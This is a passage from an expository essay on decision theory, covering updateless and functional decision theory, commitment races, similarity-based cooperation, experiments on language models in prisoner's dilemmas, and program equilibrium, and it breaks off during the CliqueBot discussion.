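4. The predictor can follow steps 1 to 3 without simulating anything. She concludes that the agent will take both boxes and leaves box B empty.
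5. The agent gets $1,000.

Neither side has made a false prediction. An agent without enough computing power to run the simulation could still treat the prediction as depending on its choice, and a predictor who knew this would fill the box.

UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy before any observation comes in, but that doesn't help here. The agent observes nothing, so its only policies are "one box" and "two boxes". It derives the prediction from its description of the problem, which it has from the start, so it already knows that box B is empty when it compares the two policies.

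A version with proofs shows that the outcome depends on more than computing power. The predictor searches for proofs up to a fixed length in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough to prove that PA is sound. The agent searches PA proofs without that limit. It looks first for a proof that some act pays $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, and takes the first act for which it finds one. If the predictor has filled box B, PA can prove this by retracing her finite search, so the agent finds a proof that two-boxing pays $1,001,000. If she has left the box empty, the best the agent can prove is that two-boxing pays $1,000. The agent takes both boxes in either case. ZFC has a short proof of this, so the predictor finds it and leaves box B empty.

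The result changes if the agent and the predictor swap axioms and search limits. An agent that reasons in ZFC knows that the predictor's PA proofs are sound, so it can prove that the box is full exactly when it takes one box. It then takes one box and gets the million. In the failing case, the agent gets $1,000, though its defenders have some reason to say that it should take both boxes, because it has no proof that the predictor's axioms are reliable.

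### A coin made of mathematics

Counterfactual mugging also has a logical version, in which Omega uses a distant binary digit of π instead of a coin toss. If the digit is 1, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it is 0, Omega pays the agent $100, provided it predicts that the agent would have paid had the digit been 1. Before calculating the digit, the agent gives each value a probability of 50%, so a policy of paying looks as good as it does with a fair coin. Once the agent calculates that the digit is 1, paying looks like a pure loss.

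If Omega tosses a real coin, a UDT agent evaluates its policy using the probabilities it held before the toss. This doesn't work if Omega uses a digit of π instead, because the digit's value was always fixed, and a prior that obeys the laws of probability gives that value probability 1 from the start. To pay Omega, the agent needs to evaluate its policy using what it believed about mathematics before it calculated the digit.

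In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant describes a problem in which an agent takes either $5 or $10 and keeps the money. The agent learns a hidden bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, long before a predictor does. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets a large reward, provided the predictor expects that it would have taken $5 if the bit had been 0. Garrabrant argues that nobody knows how to make a logical inductor take the $5 when the bit is 0.

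Suppose the reward is $100. Taking $5 on a 0 and $10 on a 1 earns an average of $57.50, while always taking $10 earns $10. The agent nevertheless learns to take $10 every time, because no reward is available when the bit is 0, and when it is 1, the agent can no longer affect what it would have done on a 0. The predictor can foresee when the agent will explore, so unpredictable exploration doesn't cause this failure. A Bayesian agent could choose a policy using its prior for the bit, but a logical inductor's beliefs don't come from a prior that the agent could return to.

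Garrabrant thinks such cases are common, because people often need to behave the same way whether or not they have a secret, as in poker. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives an example. Alice draws a card that is High or Low and may show it to Bob. She then loses *p*² dollars, where *p* is Bob's probability that the card is High. If she shows a Low card, she loses nothing. But if she always shows Low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is High, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws a High card, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows a card, Bob's probability stays at 50% and she loses only 25 cents each time.

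### Deciding from an earlier state of belief

A logical inductor has no prior from which to choose a policy, but Demski's 2017 post *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes using one of its early states instead. The agent runs its inductor briefly and uses the resulting prices to select a policy, which here means a program that takes the inductor's later prices as input and returns an act. It then runs the inductor for much longer and gives the results to the policy. Later calculations thus play the role that observations play in UDT 1.1.

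Suppose the predictor in Agent Simulates Predictor has more computing time than the early stage allows, but less than the agent has in total. She can then reproduce the agent's choice of policy and respond to it. When the agent chooses its policy, it doesn't yet know her prediction, but it can expect her to fill the box if the policy is to one-box, so it chooses a one-boxing policy and gets the million. In the logical mugging, the agent pays if the digit is too hard to compute during the early stage.

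The method works only if the agent chooses its policy at a stage early enough that it doesn't know the prediction, but late enough that it knows the prediction depends on its policy. The post has no rule for finding such a stage and calls the method "just a dirty trick". An earlier stage covers easier calculations, but to pay Omega over a simple sum, the agent would have to choose its policy before it could do that sum, when the rest of its mathematics would be equally poor.

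Some problems have no suitable stage. Suppose a programmer runs an agent only after checking that its code will make it plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. It can choose to plant flowers in order to exist only while it does not yet know that it exists. If its axioms describe the agent itself from the outset, there is no stage at which it lacks that knowledge.

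The method also fails on Troll Bridge. The agent's early stage has to be longer for later problems in a sequence so that its beliefs improve, and eventually the stage is long enough for the agent to find the proof that crossing is bad. The agent also can't change its policy after selecting it, so it can't keep thinking about which policy would be best.

### Commitment races

When two agents can predict each other, they may want to choose early even if they have time to wait. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. A driver who swerves alone loses, but both do far worse if neither swerves. If one driver visibly throws out her steering wheel, the other does best to swerve. Daniel Kokotajlo uses this example to describe what he calls the commitment races problem. Each agent gains by committing before it learns what the other will do, because an agent that knows its opponent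 has already committed does best to give way.

An agent can bind itself without a physical device if the other can predict that it will go straight whatever it learns. Going first then means fixing one's policy before working out the other's, regardless of which agent acts earlier in time. An agent that simulates its opponent too soon is in the position of the driver who sees the other's steering wheel fly out. Both agents therefore have a reason to commit while they know little, but they crash if both do so.

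Martín Soto argued in 2024 that this reflects a trade-off no decision procedure can remove. An agent that lets its act depend on a piece of information can respond to the facts, but others may exploit the dependence. Ignoring the information prevents this exploitation but leads to some avoidable mistakes. Soto argued that looking at the information first and then deciding whether to use it doesn't help, because that decision either depends on the information, and so can be exploited, or is itself made in ignorance. What an ignorant agent should do depends on its prior, and two updateless agents with different priors may choose conflicting policies.

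Yudkowsky replied in the comments that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because it responds to new information as its past self would have wanted. Information can therefore hurt it only if another agent specifically punishes it for knowing, and that agent should lose by doing so. Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn, but said they must decide in advance which information will affect their actions, and can get this wrong. The two positions are largely compatible. Yudkowsky's argument shows that learning doesn't harm an agent, judged by its own prior. It doesn't show that two agents' priors will lead to policies that work well together, and nothing in UDT guarantees this.

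Yudkowsky expects superintelligent agents to find a way to coordinate anyway. Soto is less confident, because becoming more intelligent makes it easier for an agent to beat a person at Go but no easier to beat an equally improved copy of itself. Agents that get better at cooperating may also get better at tricking each other into accepting a smaller share of the gains.

Another reader suggested that an agent should ignore observations, as UDT does, but update on the result of every calculation. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking. It pays Omega when a coin flip decides the outcome but not when a digit of π does, and the reader was willing to accept that loss. Soto objected that others might still profit by committing before they calculate, so the compromise is safe only if nearly everyone adopts it.

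### Plans that leave something out

The earlier an agent commits, the more it is likely to have overlooked. *Embedded Agency* points out that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and SMK (2023) relax this requirement in *Open-minded updatelessness*. Their agent still doesn't update its prior on ordinary evidence. But when it thinks of a possibility it had never considered, it replaces the prior with the one it now believes it should have started with, and follows the policy that is best under that new prior. A "closed-minded" agent keeps to its original plan.

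They illustrate the difference with a game of Chicken in which a predictor moves first and Alice sees the move before responding. Suppose Alice gets 10 if only the predictor swerves, 0 if only she does, and −20 in a crash. A normal predictor foresees her policy and responds in its own interest, so it swerves if she would go straight regardless. Alice plans to go straight and expects 10. But the predictor goes straight, and it occurs to Alice for the first time that some predictors are crazy and go straight whatever she does.

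Suppose Alice decides she should have given crazy and normal predictors equal probability. Under that prior, a policy of going straight is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5, while swerving when the predictor goes straight is worth 0. An open-minded Alice therefore swerves. But a normal predictor can foresee this and go straight to make her think of crazy predictors. She then gets 0, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have gotten 10 against the same predictor.

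Macé and his co-authors use this case to prove that no version of updatelessness can always meet two attractive requirements. The first, ex-ante optimality, is that the agent follows the best policy by its revised prior. The second is that nobody can exploit the agent by making it aware of something. Here only swerving meets the first requirement and only going straight meets the second. If Alice thought that just 10% of predictors were crazy, going straight would be worth 7 and would meet both.

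They define a version of the theory for each requirement and prefer the one that is ex-ante optimal. That seems right for an agent that trusts its revised prior, since Alice lets normal predictors exploit her only because she thinks a crash with a crazy one is likely enough to justify it. But the theory doesn't include a method for choosing the revised prior. One popular rule, which keeps the relative probabilities of the old hypotheses unchanged, fails when the new idea is itself evidence for one of them over another.

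### Learning which prior to use

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) argues that an agent may need to revise its prior even if it hasn't overlooked anything. Suppose Omega comes back every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss, and would have paid $10,000 a week if the coin had landed the other way. A UDT agent pays forever, even if Omega uses a single digit of π instead of a coin. Demski expects many people to start feeling foolish by the hundredth week.

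In a second example, which doesn't rely on that feeling, an agent's prior gives a 50% chance that it will end up in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards richly reward agents whose policy is to update like everyone else. If the agent ends up on Earth, it therefore refuses to pay Omega, to secure rewards in a world it can see it isn't in. UDT is supposed to pay in counterfactual mugging, but it does so only if nothing else in the prior interferes, and an agent needs a broad prior, with many strange worlds in it, to learn at all.

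In the comments on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Dai objected that ordinary Bayesians have the same trouble, since they might start out convinced that a god will reward them after death for not eating apples. Dai's answer was that a reasonable prior would give such ideas little weight. Demski replied that UDT has a further problem, because evidence can't reduce the weight of Lizard World once the agent has arrived on Earth. When another reader suggested that worlds with opposite incentives would cancel out, Demski admitted overstating the case but still expected imaginary worlds to influence many decisions.

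Demski considers one remedy, updating after a delay, without fully endorsing it. The agent follows UDT with a prior that includes everything it had learned up to some earlier time, which keeps moving forward. It pays Omega at first and eventually stops. One objection is that such an agent would want to rewrite itself so that it never updated. Demski replies that it would want this only if it trusted its original prior, and an agent still working out which prior is right has no reason to.

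*Geometric UDT*, which Demski posted in November 2025, turns this into a definite rule. The example is an AI that has to find out whether people value rainbows or puppies, with each equally likely at the start. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 to people who value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 to people who value puppies. The AI will quickly learn which world it is in. A "nosy" hypothesis also counts what the AI would have done in the other world, and counts it just as much:

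| Policy | Expected value, ordinary hypotheses | Expected value, nosy hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make what people value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what people don't value | 0 | 95 |

With nosy hypotheses, UDT always makes rainbows, even when all the evidence shows that people want puppies.

Geometric UDT treats the hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. If they can't agree, the AI does what an updating agent would do. Otherwise, it chooses the policy that maximises the product of their gains over that fallback, which is the Nash bargaining solution from game theory. In the table's nosy case, the fallback gives the rainbow hypothesis 100 and the puppy hypothesis 90. Neither can gain unless the other loses, so the AI makes what people value. If each product were worth 150 when made in the other world, both hypotheses would gain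 from a swap, by 50 and 60, so the AI would make it.

One reader objected that if people care about both worlds equally under both hypotheses, always making rainbows is the right answer. Demski replied that the AI's probabilities describe uncertainty about people's true values, and that Geometric UDT does well by those values whatever they are. The guarantee is weaker than this suggests, because it is only that Geometric UDT does at least as well as updating by the standards of every hypothesis. People with nosy rainbow values would get 200 from ordinary UDT but only 100 from Geometric UDT.

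Bargaining also weakens the case for paying Omega. If the two results of the toss count as separate hypotheses, the one under which the agent pays gets nothing in return, so a bargain would include paying in a single mugging only as part of a larger deal. A single pair of exactly opposed hypotheses can also spoil the whole negotiation. Whatever helps one hurts the other, so the highest possible product is zero, and the rule no longer favours policies that improve on the fallback for all the other hypotheses. If the prior is broad enough to include the opposite of every hypothesis, no policy does better than updating under all of them at once.

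### How far back to go

Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, doubts that agents should be held to their early beliefs. Bayesians want an agent's beliefs to be consistent with each other and over time. They can tolerate some arbitrariness in the prior because evidence tends to bring agents with different reasonable priors into agreement. A UDT agent gives up this convergence because its first beliefs keep governing its choices however much it learns. Wyeth objects that when those beliefs include mathematics, an early mathematical mistake may lead the agent to follow a bad strategy forever.

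Wyeth also found that UDT's supporters disagree about how far back the agent should go. Some would have it go back to before it existed, since its creator may have predicted its behaviour, but it would then know nothing about the universe. If it goes back only to a time when it knew the basic facts, it could have made its commitments then. UDT's remaining advantage is for agents with limited computing power, which can't think of every useful commitment at once and may recognise some only later.

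Wyeth's alternative is an EDT agent that uses everything it currently knows, including mathematics, to choose a future policy, then rewrites itself to follow that policy. It would one-box in Newcomb problems that it had anticipated. Wyeth concedes that this isn't a tidy theory, because the agent might rewrite itself repeatedly into something hard to understand. It might also start rewriting itself as soon as it starts running, when it knows as little as the UDT agent's earliest self.

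## Agents whose procedures are similar but not identical

Two people, or two AI systems from different companies, hardly ever run exactly the same procedure, as an agent and its twin do in a thought experiment. For agents that are only similar, a theory based on logical correlation has to specify how much one agent's choice depends on the other's. FDT's equation takes this dependence as given. Soares and Levinstein have an FDT agent cooperate even with a twin who runs only a close approximation of her algorithm, but they don't explain why an approximation is enough.

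### Whether two machines run the same algorithm

William MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that there is no objective fact even about whether two agents run the same algorithm. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign when ours doesn't and omits it when ours does. For 2 + 2, the foreign calculator displays −4. If the minus sign has its usual meaning there, the foreign calculator computes the sum and then reverses its sign, which is a different algorithm. If the sign marks positive numbers in that country, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. On MacAskill's view, the calculators are just two physical processes, and which algorithm each one runs depends on how people interpret its inputs and outputs.

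The same is true of a predictor who simulates the agent. FDT recommends taking one box if we interpret the simulation as running her algorithm, and both boxes if we interpret it as running a different one. A theory of physical computation might rule out the odd interpretations, but MacAskill points out that most such theories let one process run many algorithms at once. If some part of the US economy happened to match the agent's algorithm, then supposing that the algorithm had a different output would also mean supposing that the economy was different.

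Many predictors don't simulate anyone. One might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. An FDT agent would treat this as mere correlation and take both boxes. Demski suggested that FDT's supporters could simply accept that verdict. MacAskill thinks this gives up much of the theory's appeal, because the intuition in favour of one-boxing never depended on how the predictor works. He may be right about the intuition, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue for one-boxing because the predictor has modelled the agent's reasoning. They use the same distinction between modelling and mere correlation to justify smoking in the lesion case.

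The distinction leads to another objection, which MacAskill makes with a series of cases. In the first, a physical condition, such as a lesion, makes people inclined to take one box and also causes money to appear in it. FDT recommends taking both boxes. In the last, the money appears because somebody examines the condition, works out that it will make this person take one box, and fills the box. FDT's supporters would presumably take one box in this case. In the cases between, the examiners understand more and more of what they are doing, so at some point a tiny change in the examiner must reverse FDT's recommendation.

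EDT's advice also reverses when a predictor's reliability passes 0.5005, so a reversal isn't strange in itself. But EDT assigns the two acts almost equal value near that point, whereas FDT's values jump if logical dependence is all or nothing. With an examiner who is right 99% of the time, two-boxing is $1,000 better just before FDT's advice reverses, and one-boxing is $979,000 better just after.

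The agent could smooth out the jump by assigning a probability *s* to the hypothesis that the examiner's prediction depends on her procedure. The advantage of one-boxing is then *s* × $979,000 − (1 − *s*) × $1,000, which is positive once *s* is above about 0.1%. But this only works if there is a fact about whether the prediction depends on her procedure, and the calculator example was meant to show that there is no such fact.

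### Two approximations of one theory

*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* argues that even if algorithms have definite identities, logical dependence is too fragile to produce cooperation between real agents. Nobody can carry out all the calculations that an ideal updateless theory requires. Two agents who both accept the theory will therefore approximate it, perhaps by sampling some of the possible outcomes or using rules of thumb for planning, and their approximations will probably differ. In a graph of the situation, arrows run from the ideal theory to each approximation and from each approximation to that agent's act, but not from one approximation to the other.

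In Soares and Fallenstein's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 3 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector. A logically causal agent sets the output of her own approximation. This has no effect on the other approximation, so she defects for the same reason a CDT agent does, and her opponent also defects.

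A logically evidential agent conditions on her output instead. Her output is evidence of what the ideal theory recommends, and therefore of what the other player will do. Let *p* be the probability that the two acts match, whichever act she takes:

- Cooperate: *p* × 2
- Defect: *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 3 = 3 − 2*p*

Cooperating is better when *p* is above 75%.

The post assumes that each agent does what the ideal theory recommends with some probability, and that the two agents' errors are independent. To find how good the approximations must be to reach that threshold, let this probability be *q* for both, and suppose the agent initially thinks the ideal theory is equally likely to recommend either act. The acts match if both agents follow the ideal or both depart from it, so *p* = *q*² + (1 − *q*)².

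| How often each follows the ideal (*q*) | Chance of a match (*p*) | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | 1.36 | 1.64 |
| 85% | 74.5% | 1.49 | 1.51 |
| 90% | 82% | 1.64 | 1.36 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 1.81 | 1.19 |

The evidential agent cooperates once *q* exceeds about 85.4%, but only while she is unsure what the ideal theory recommends. If she works that out, her own act gives her no further evidence about the other player, so she defects. The post therefore requires that nothing the agent knows "screens off" one act from the other.

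For the logically causal agent, cooperating is better when the probability *s* that both players happen to use exactly the same approximation is above 50%. The post argues that *s* will be far smaller than this, because there are probably infinitely many ways to approximate a theory and the slightest difference between two approximations makes them separate algorithms.

Whether an agent's decision changes a similar agent's act depends on which node represents the decision. Yudkowsky and Soares let two calculators depend on the same sum even if a cosmic ray might corrupt one display. One could describe an approximation of UDT in the same way, as the ideal function plus errors. An agent changes both players' acts if she sets the ideal function's output, but only her own if she sets the output of her approximation. The post chooses the second description because the approximation is the program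 she actually runs. A commenter thought this took the rules for logical nodes too seriously. The commenter saw the nodes as practical devices for modelling what happens when one decides, which agents who care about different things may draw differently. That would permit cooperation, but it would also mean that the agent's source code doesn't determine the graph.

### Attempts to restore the link

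The post considers whether logically causal agents could cooperate if they applied the ideal theory exactly in easy cases, such as a textbook prisoner's dilemma, and approximated it only in hard ones. Both acts would then depend on a single node for the easy cases. The post objects that the agents would have to draw the line between easy and hard in exactly the same place, because the post treats a node as a complete table of situations and acts. An agent with more computing power would probably count more cases as easy. This objection is weaker against FDT's equation, which has a separate node for each input. Two agents could therefore share the node for the prisoner's dilemma while disagreeing about other cases. The post also argues that important real situations are too messy for anyone to apply the ideal theory exactly, an argument that doesn't depend on how the nodes are drawn.

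Agents might instead settle on an obvious common method of approximation. This would raise the probability that they match, which helps evidential agents. Causal agents would have to agree on every detail of the method, and the agent with more computing power would have to give up some accuracy to use it.

Each agent could try acting as if she were setting the ideal theory's output, since she knows that both agents' approximations depend on it. The post argues that this defeats itself. Each agent imagines that she is the ideal reasoner and that her opponent only imagines being one. She expects the opponent to cooperate because it believes it faces another ideal reasoner, so she defects. Since both agents reason this way, both defect. They could avoid this by choosing a policy as if they didn't yet know how sophisticated they were, but then they might have to decide without their best methods.

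Newcomb's problem is easier for the causal version. If the predictor approximates the agent's own approximation of the ideal theory, rather than the ideal theory itself, an arrow runs from her procedure to the prediction and she takes one box. If the predictor is just a good psychologist, she may take both.

The evidential version can also fail. Two agents that develop from simple principles, rather than start with a finished theory, may be only weakly correlated. An agent with little computing power may not notice the correlation. Unequal payoffs put the players in different situations, though the players can partly get around this by choosing a policy for both roles before learning which one they have.

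The post concludes only that people who want an updateless theory to cooperate with similar opponents have a reason to prefer the evidential version. It acknowledges that the causal version is usually thought to do better in Troll Bridge.

### Relabelling one procedure as another

Pragmatic FDT (p-FDT), a proposal from 2026, doesn't try to define when two algorithms are the same. The agent looks for processes that she can treat as copies of her own procedure after a change of labels, and uses a connection only if it benefits her. She decides in four steps:

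1. She works out which act CDT recommends and its expected utility. This is her baseline.
2. She searches for relabellings that probably map her decision procedure onto some process in the world.
3. For each relabelling, she finds the best policy on the assumption that choosing it also settles what the other process does. She weights the result by the probability that the relabelling is correct, and otherwise expects the world to behave as in her causal calculation.
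4. If any of these policies beats the baseline, she adopts the best one. If none does, she takes the baseline act.

Let *f* be the agent's procedure and *g* the other process. A relabelling φ pairs inputs of *f* with inputs of *g*, and outputs with outputs. It fits if g(φ(*x*)) = φ(f(*x*)) for every input *x* that it covers. For MacAskill's calculators, φ leaves the inputs alone and adds or removes the minus sign on the outputs, so the agent can use the connection without deciding what the sign means. A relabelling may also cover only part of what the two processes do. For example, to play against a copy of herself, the agent only needs to know that both will cooperate or both will defect.

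In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose she expects the other player to defect if the relabelling is wrong. Her baseline is then mutual defection, which is worth 1. Cooperating is worth 2*s*, where *s* is the probability that the relabelling is correct, so she cooperates when *s* is above 50%.

This is a definite procedure only if something supplies the relabellings and their probabilities, and p-FDT relies on judgement for that. It recommends the methods people already use to tell whether two programs do the same job. Identical code on two machines is the easy case, apart from hardware faults and timing differences. Two sorting programs can give the same results without sharing any code. If the agent can't see inside a process, she can feed it many inputs and look for one where its output differs from that of her own procedure. If somebody claims to predict people, she can run randomised trials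 to check whether the predictions follow people's decisions or only something correlated with them, such as a gene.

The formal condition alone can't show that two processes are logically dependent, because some relabelling fits any two processes over a single decision. If *f* returns "cooperate" and *g* returns "defect", φ can pair those two outputs. Only a wider range of inputs, or some knowledge of how the processes work, can show that *g* would have returned something else if *f* had. The same requirement is meant to exclude the US economy, since nobody has found a mapping between it and a person's brain that the person could use. So p-FDT moves the problem of logical dependence into the agent's estimate of *s*. A skilled person can often make a reasonable guess, but there is no definition of the right one.

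Step 4 can also fail when she faces an exact copy of herself. Suppose she is certain that the other player is her copy, but her causal calculation gives it a 60% chance of cooperating. She then values defecting at 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2, which is more than the 2 from mutual cooperation, so she keeps to the baseline and defects. Her copy does the same, and each gets 1. To avoid this, she would have to evaluate the baseline act under the relabelling as well.

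The proposal allows its advice to change as the predictor becomes more sophisticated. An agent who follows it takes both boxes if the predictor knows only her nationality, usually takes both if the predictor is a perceptive human with limited insight, and takes one if the predictor simulates her. If she is clever enough to tell whether she is inside the simulation, she takes one box when simulated and both when real. Weighting by *s* at least makes the values change gradually as the evidence for a connection improves.

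### Policies that see how different they are

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues show in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023) that similarity can support cooperation without any theory of logical dependence. In their setup, two people each submit a policy to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma for them. Before acting, each policy receives a number that measures how much the two policies differ, which is far less information than programs get from reading each other's source code.

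In the simplest case, a policy consists of a threshold and cooperates if the number it receives is no higher than that threshold. The number is the gap between the two policies' thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each policy. Suppose each person gets 3 if both policies cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If both people submit a threshold of 1, the policies always cooperate.

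If one of them lowers her threshold to 0.9, she creates a gap of 0.1. Her policy then cooperates only when its error is at most 0.8, so it defects 20% of the time. The other policy cooperates when its error is at most 0.9, so it defects 10% of the time. Defecting always raises her payoff by 1, so she gains 0.2 on average, but each defection by the other player lowers her payoff by 3, so she loses 0.3 on average. Her average payoff falls from 3 to 2.9, so she does better to keep the threshold at 1.

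Cooperation is one equilibrium, but so are always defecting and any threshold between 0 and 1 that the two people share. The equilibria also depend on how the errors are distributed. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the payoffs are 2, 1, 3 and 0, no equilibrium threshold is higher than the most likely error, so the policies cooperate at most half the time.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and their co-authors prove that a suitable measure of difference can support any outcome that gives each player at least what she could guarantee herself. Some of these outcomes are lopsided, with one player always cooperating and the other defecting a third of the time. The measure that supports such an outcome treats one designated pair of policies as similar and everything else as different, so it barely measures similarity. They therefore require the measure to treat the players symmetrically, to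 be lowest for copies, and to reveal little about the other policy when its value is high. Under these conditions, in symmetric games where each player's act adds a fixed amount to each payoff, the players receive equal payoffs in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both of them. Otherwise the worse-off player could gain by submitting a copy of the other's policy.

They also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate this way in a more complex prisoner's dilemma, where each player gets −1 for mutual cooperation and −5 for mutual defection. When two networks took turns improving their responses to each other, they ended up at or near mutual defection in all 26 runs. In another 28 runs, each network first practised against copies of itself and against random opponents. The pair reached partial cooperation in 26 of these runs, and the average payoff over all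 28 was about −2.77. The networks cooperated almost fully after the practice stage, then cooperated less as they trained against each other.

Even a causal decision theorist has a reason to submit a policy that cooperates with similar policies, because submitting a different policy changes the number the other policy receives. The result therefore doesn't depend on the people who submit the policies accepting EDT or FDT. It shows what a designer should build if the agents will learn how similar they are, but not how an agent should reason if her choice has no effect on what the other player sees.

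### Language models that receive a similarity score

Language models are a natural test case because many deployed agents run on the same model or on models with similar training. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected; if only one defected, the defector got 3 and the cooperator got 0. The researchers told each model that the other agent's decision-making was some percentage similar to its own, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, that both agents had this information, and that each was trying to maximise its own points. They collected ten answers for each setting.

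With no mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, with full cooperation starting somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, 70% of the time, and went back to defecting as the score rose further. GPT-4o chose fairly randomly throughout.

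To explain the switch, Kundu and colleagues define an equilibrium in which an agent who considers changing her strategy expects the other player to make the same change with probability *b*, and otherwise to carry on as before. This is a Nash equilibrium when *b* is 0. When *b* is 1, the players act like exact copies and choose whatever is best for everyone if all do it. For values in between, an agent who considers abandoning mutual cooperation expects a payoff of *b* × 1 + (1 − *b*) × 3. If *b* is at least 50%, this is no better than the 2 she gets from mutual cooperation.

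The threshold for the match probability *p* was 75% under the assumption that a player who doesn't match the agent's choice does the opposite. A few language models also assumed this in their written reasoning, but most often the models assumed that a co-player who didn't match them would defect. Models that defected even at a match probability of 100% tended to treat the other agent as a separate decision-maker they couldn't influence, as CDT does.

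The equilibrium correctly predicts some changes in behaviour. Adding 3 points to a player's payoff whenever the other cooperates lowers the threshold to 20%, and Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B almost always cooperated once scores reached 10% to 30%. Its predictions are less accurate for larger groups. The models cooperated much less in a three-player game, even though the threshold was again 50%.

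A score is a good reason to cooperate only if it helps predict how the other agent will choose. Kundu and colleagues told five of the models that the scores came from sets of test questions on topics such as morality, personality and expert knowledge, and the topic made little difference. Only DeepSeek and Gemma mostly disregarded scores that supposedly came from random coin tosses and die rolls. When a random score reached 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%.

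The researchers then calculated real scores for pairs of models, usually from how often their answers agreed. They also had each model judge its similarity to another after reading the other's answers and explanations. The average payoffs show how much cooperation followed, with 1 for mutual defection and 2 for mutual cooperation:

| Test questions | Score from agreement between answers | Score from the models' own judgement |
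|---|---|---|
| Moral choices | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Newcomb-like problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Expert knowledge | 1.02 | 1.62 |

The models rarely gave the same answers to the expert questions, but they judged themselves similar and cooperated on that basis. This benefited them because their opponents made the same mistake. An opponent that ignored the score could have exploited them.

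Other experiments suggest that the expected correlation matters more than identity. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models and found that the models cooperated as much with a stranger whose policy correlated with their own as with a correlated copy. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) have language models infer similarity from a history of interactions instead of receiving a score. This is closer to the situation of an agent who has to find the correlation herself, as in the Meulemans and colleagues model of a twin who may not be a twin.

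### A group of authors as one decision-maker

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) applies logical correlation to the people or organisations that write strategies. In this game, a "dictator" has an endowment of 60 and either splits it equally with a passive recipient or keeps it all. Each strategy is a short written document, and the dictator's choice may depend on the recipient's document. A language model reads both documents and determines the dictator's choice. A player who receives an amount *v* gets utility ln(1 + *v*), so sharing gives each player about 3.43, while taking everything gives the dictator about 4.11 and the recipient 0.

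Some authors care only about their own strategy's payoff, some about the total welfare of all players, and some about a mixture. An author who wants to maximise total welfare and chooses alone treats the games among other people's strategies as fixed. Glass argues that an FDT author would not, because all the welfare-maximising authors face the same problem with the same evidence and objective, which makes their conclusions logically correlated. Each should therefore choose as if deciding for the whole group, which Glass calls the "correlated altruist bloc".

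To find the bloc's best choice, Glass tests nine strategies in turn. For each one, Glass assigns the strategy to every member of the bloc, lets the other authors adjust until the mix of strategies is stable, and scores the strategy by the average welfare of the resulting population.

Always sharing ranks eighth, ahead of only always taking, whether the bloc makes up 5% or 50% of the authors. Self-interested authors respond to it with strategies that exploit it. The best strategy is Cooperation coalition, which shares with cooperators but takes from defectors and from anyone who would share with defectors. Mirror and Chivalry score within 0.001 of it. Mirror shares only with recipients who would share with it, and Chivalry treats each recipient as that recipient would treat someone who always shares. A bloc that uses one of these three strategies makes defection less profitable, which raises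 welfare even in games the bloc doesn't play.

Authors who choose individually also end up favouring conditional strategies, so Glass's advice to altruists doesn't depend on accepting FDT. The bloc model relies on the strong assumption that authors with the same objective all make the same choice, although they can share an objective without sharing a procedure for pursuing it. In the individual model, Glass assumes that even ideally rational authors with the same objective spread their choices over several strategies, because their private circumstances and judgement differ. If their reasoning were only similar, an author would also need to know how likely the others were to make the same choice as her, which she couldn't infer from the size of the bloc.

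## Programs that read each other's source code

Glass's dictator game relies on a language model to judge how one written strategy applies to another. If the strategies are computer programs, their code determines this. Suppose two people each write a program to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and each program receives the other's source code before it chooses. To find out what would happen if one player submitted a different program, we give the new code to the other program and work out what each would choose. We don't need to draw a graph of logical dependence or imagine a fixed function returning a different output.

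In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium for this setting as a pair of programs such that neither author could get a higher payoff by replacing only her own. It is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs instead of acts. The payoffs below are again 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator.

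### Cooperating only with copies

CliqueBot cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. (It can refer to its own code by quining.) Two CliqueBots cooperate and get 2 each. CliqueBot defects against any other program, so an author who submits one gets at most 1. The pair of CliqueBots is therefore a program equilibrium, even though mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of the ordinary game.

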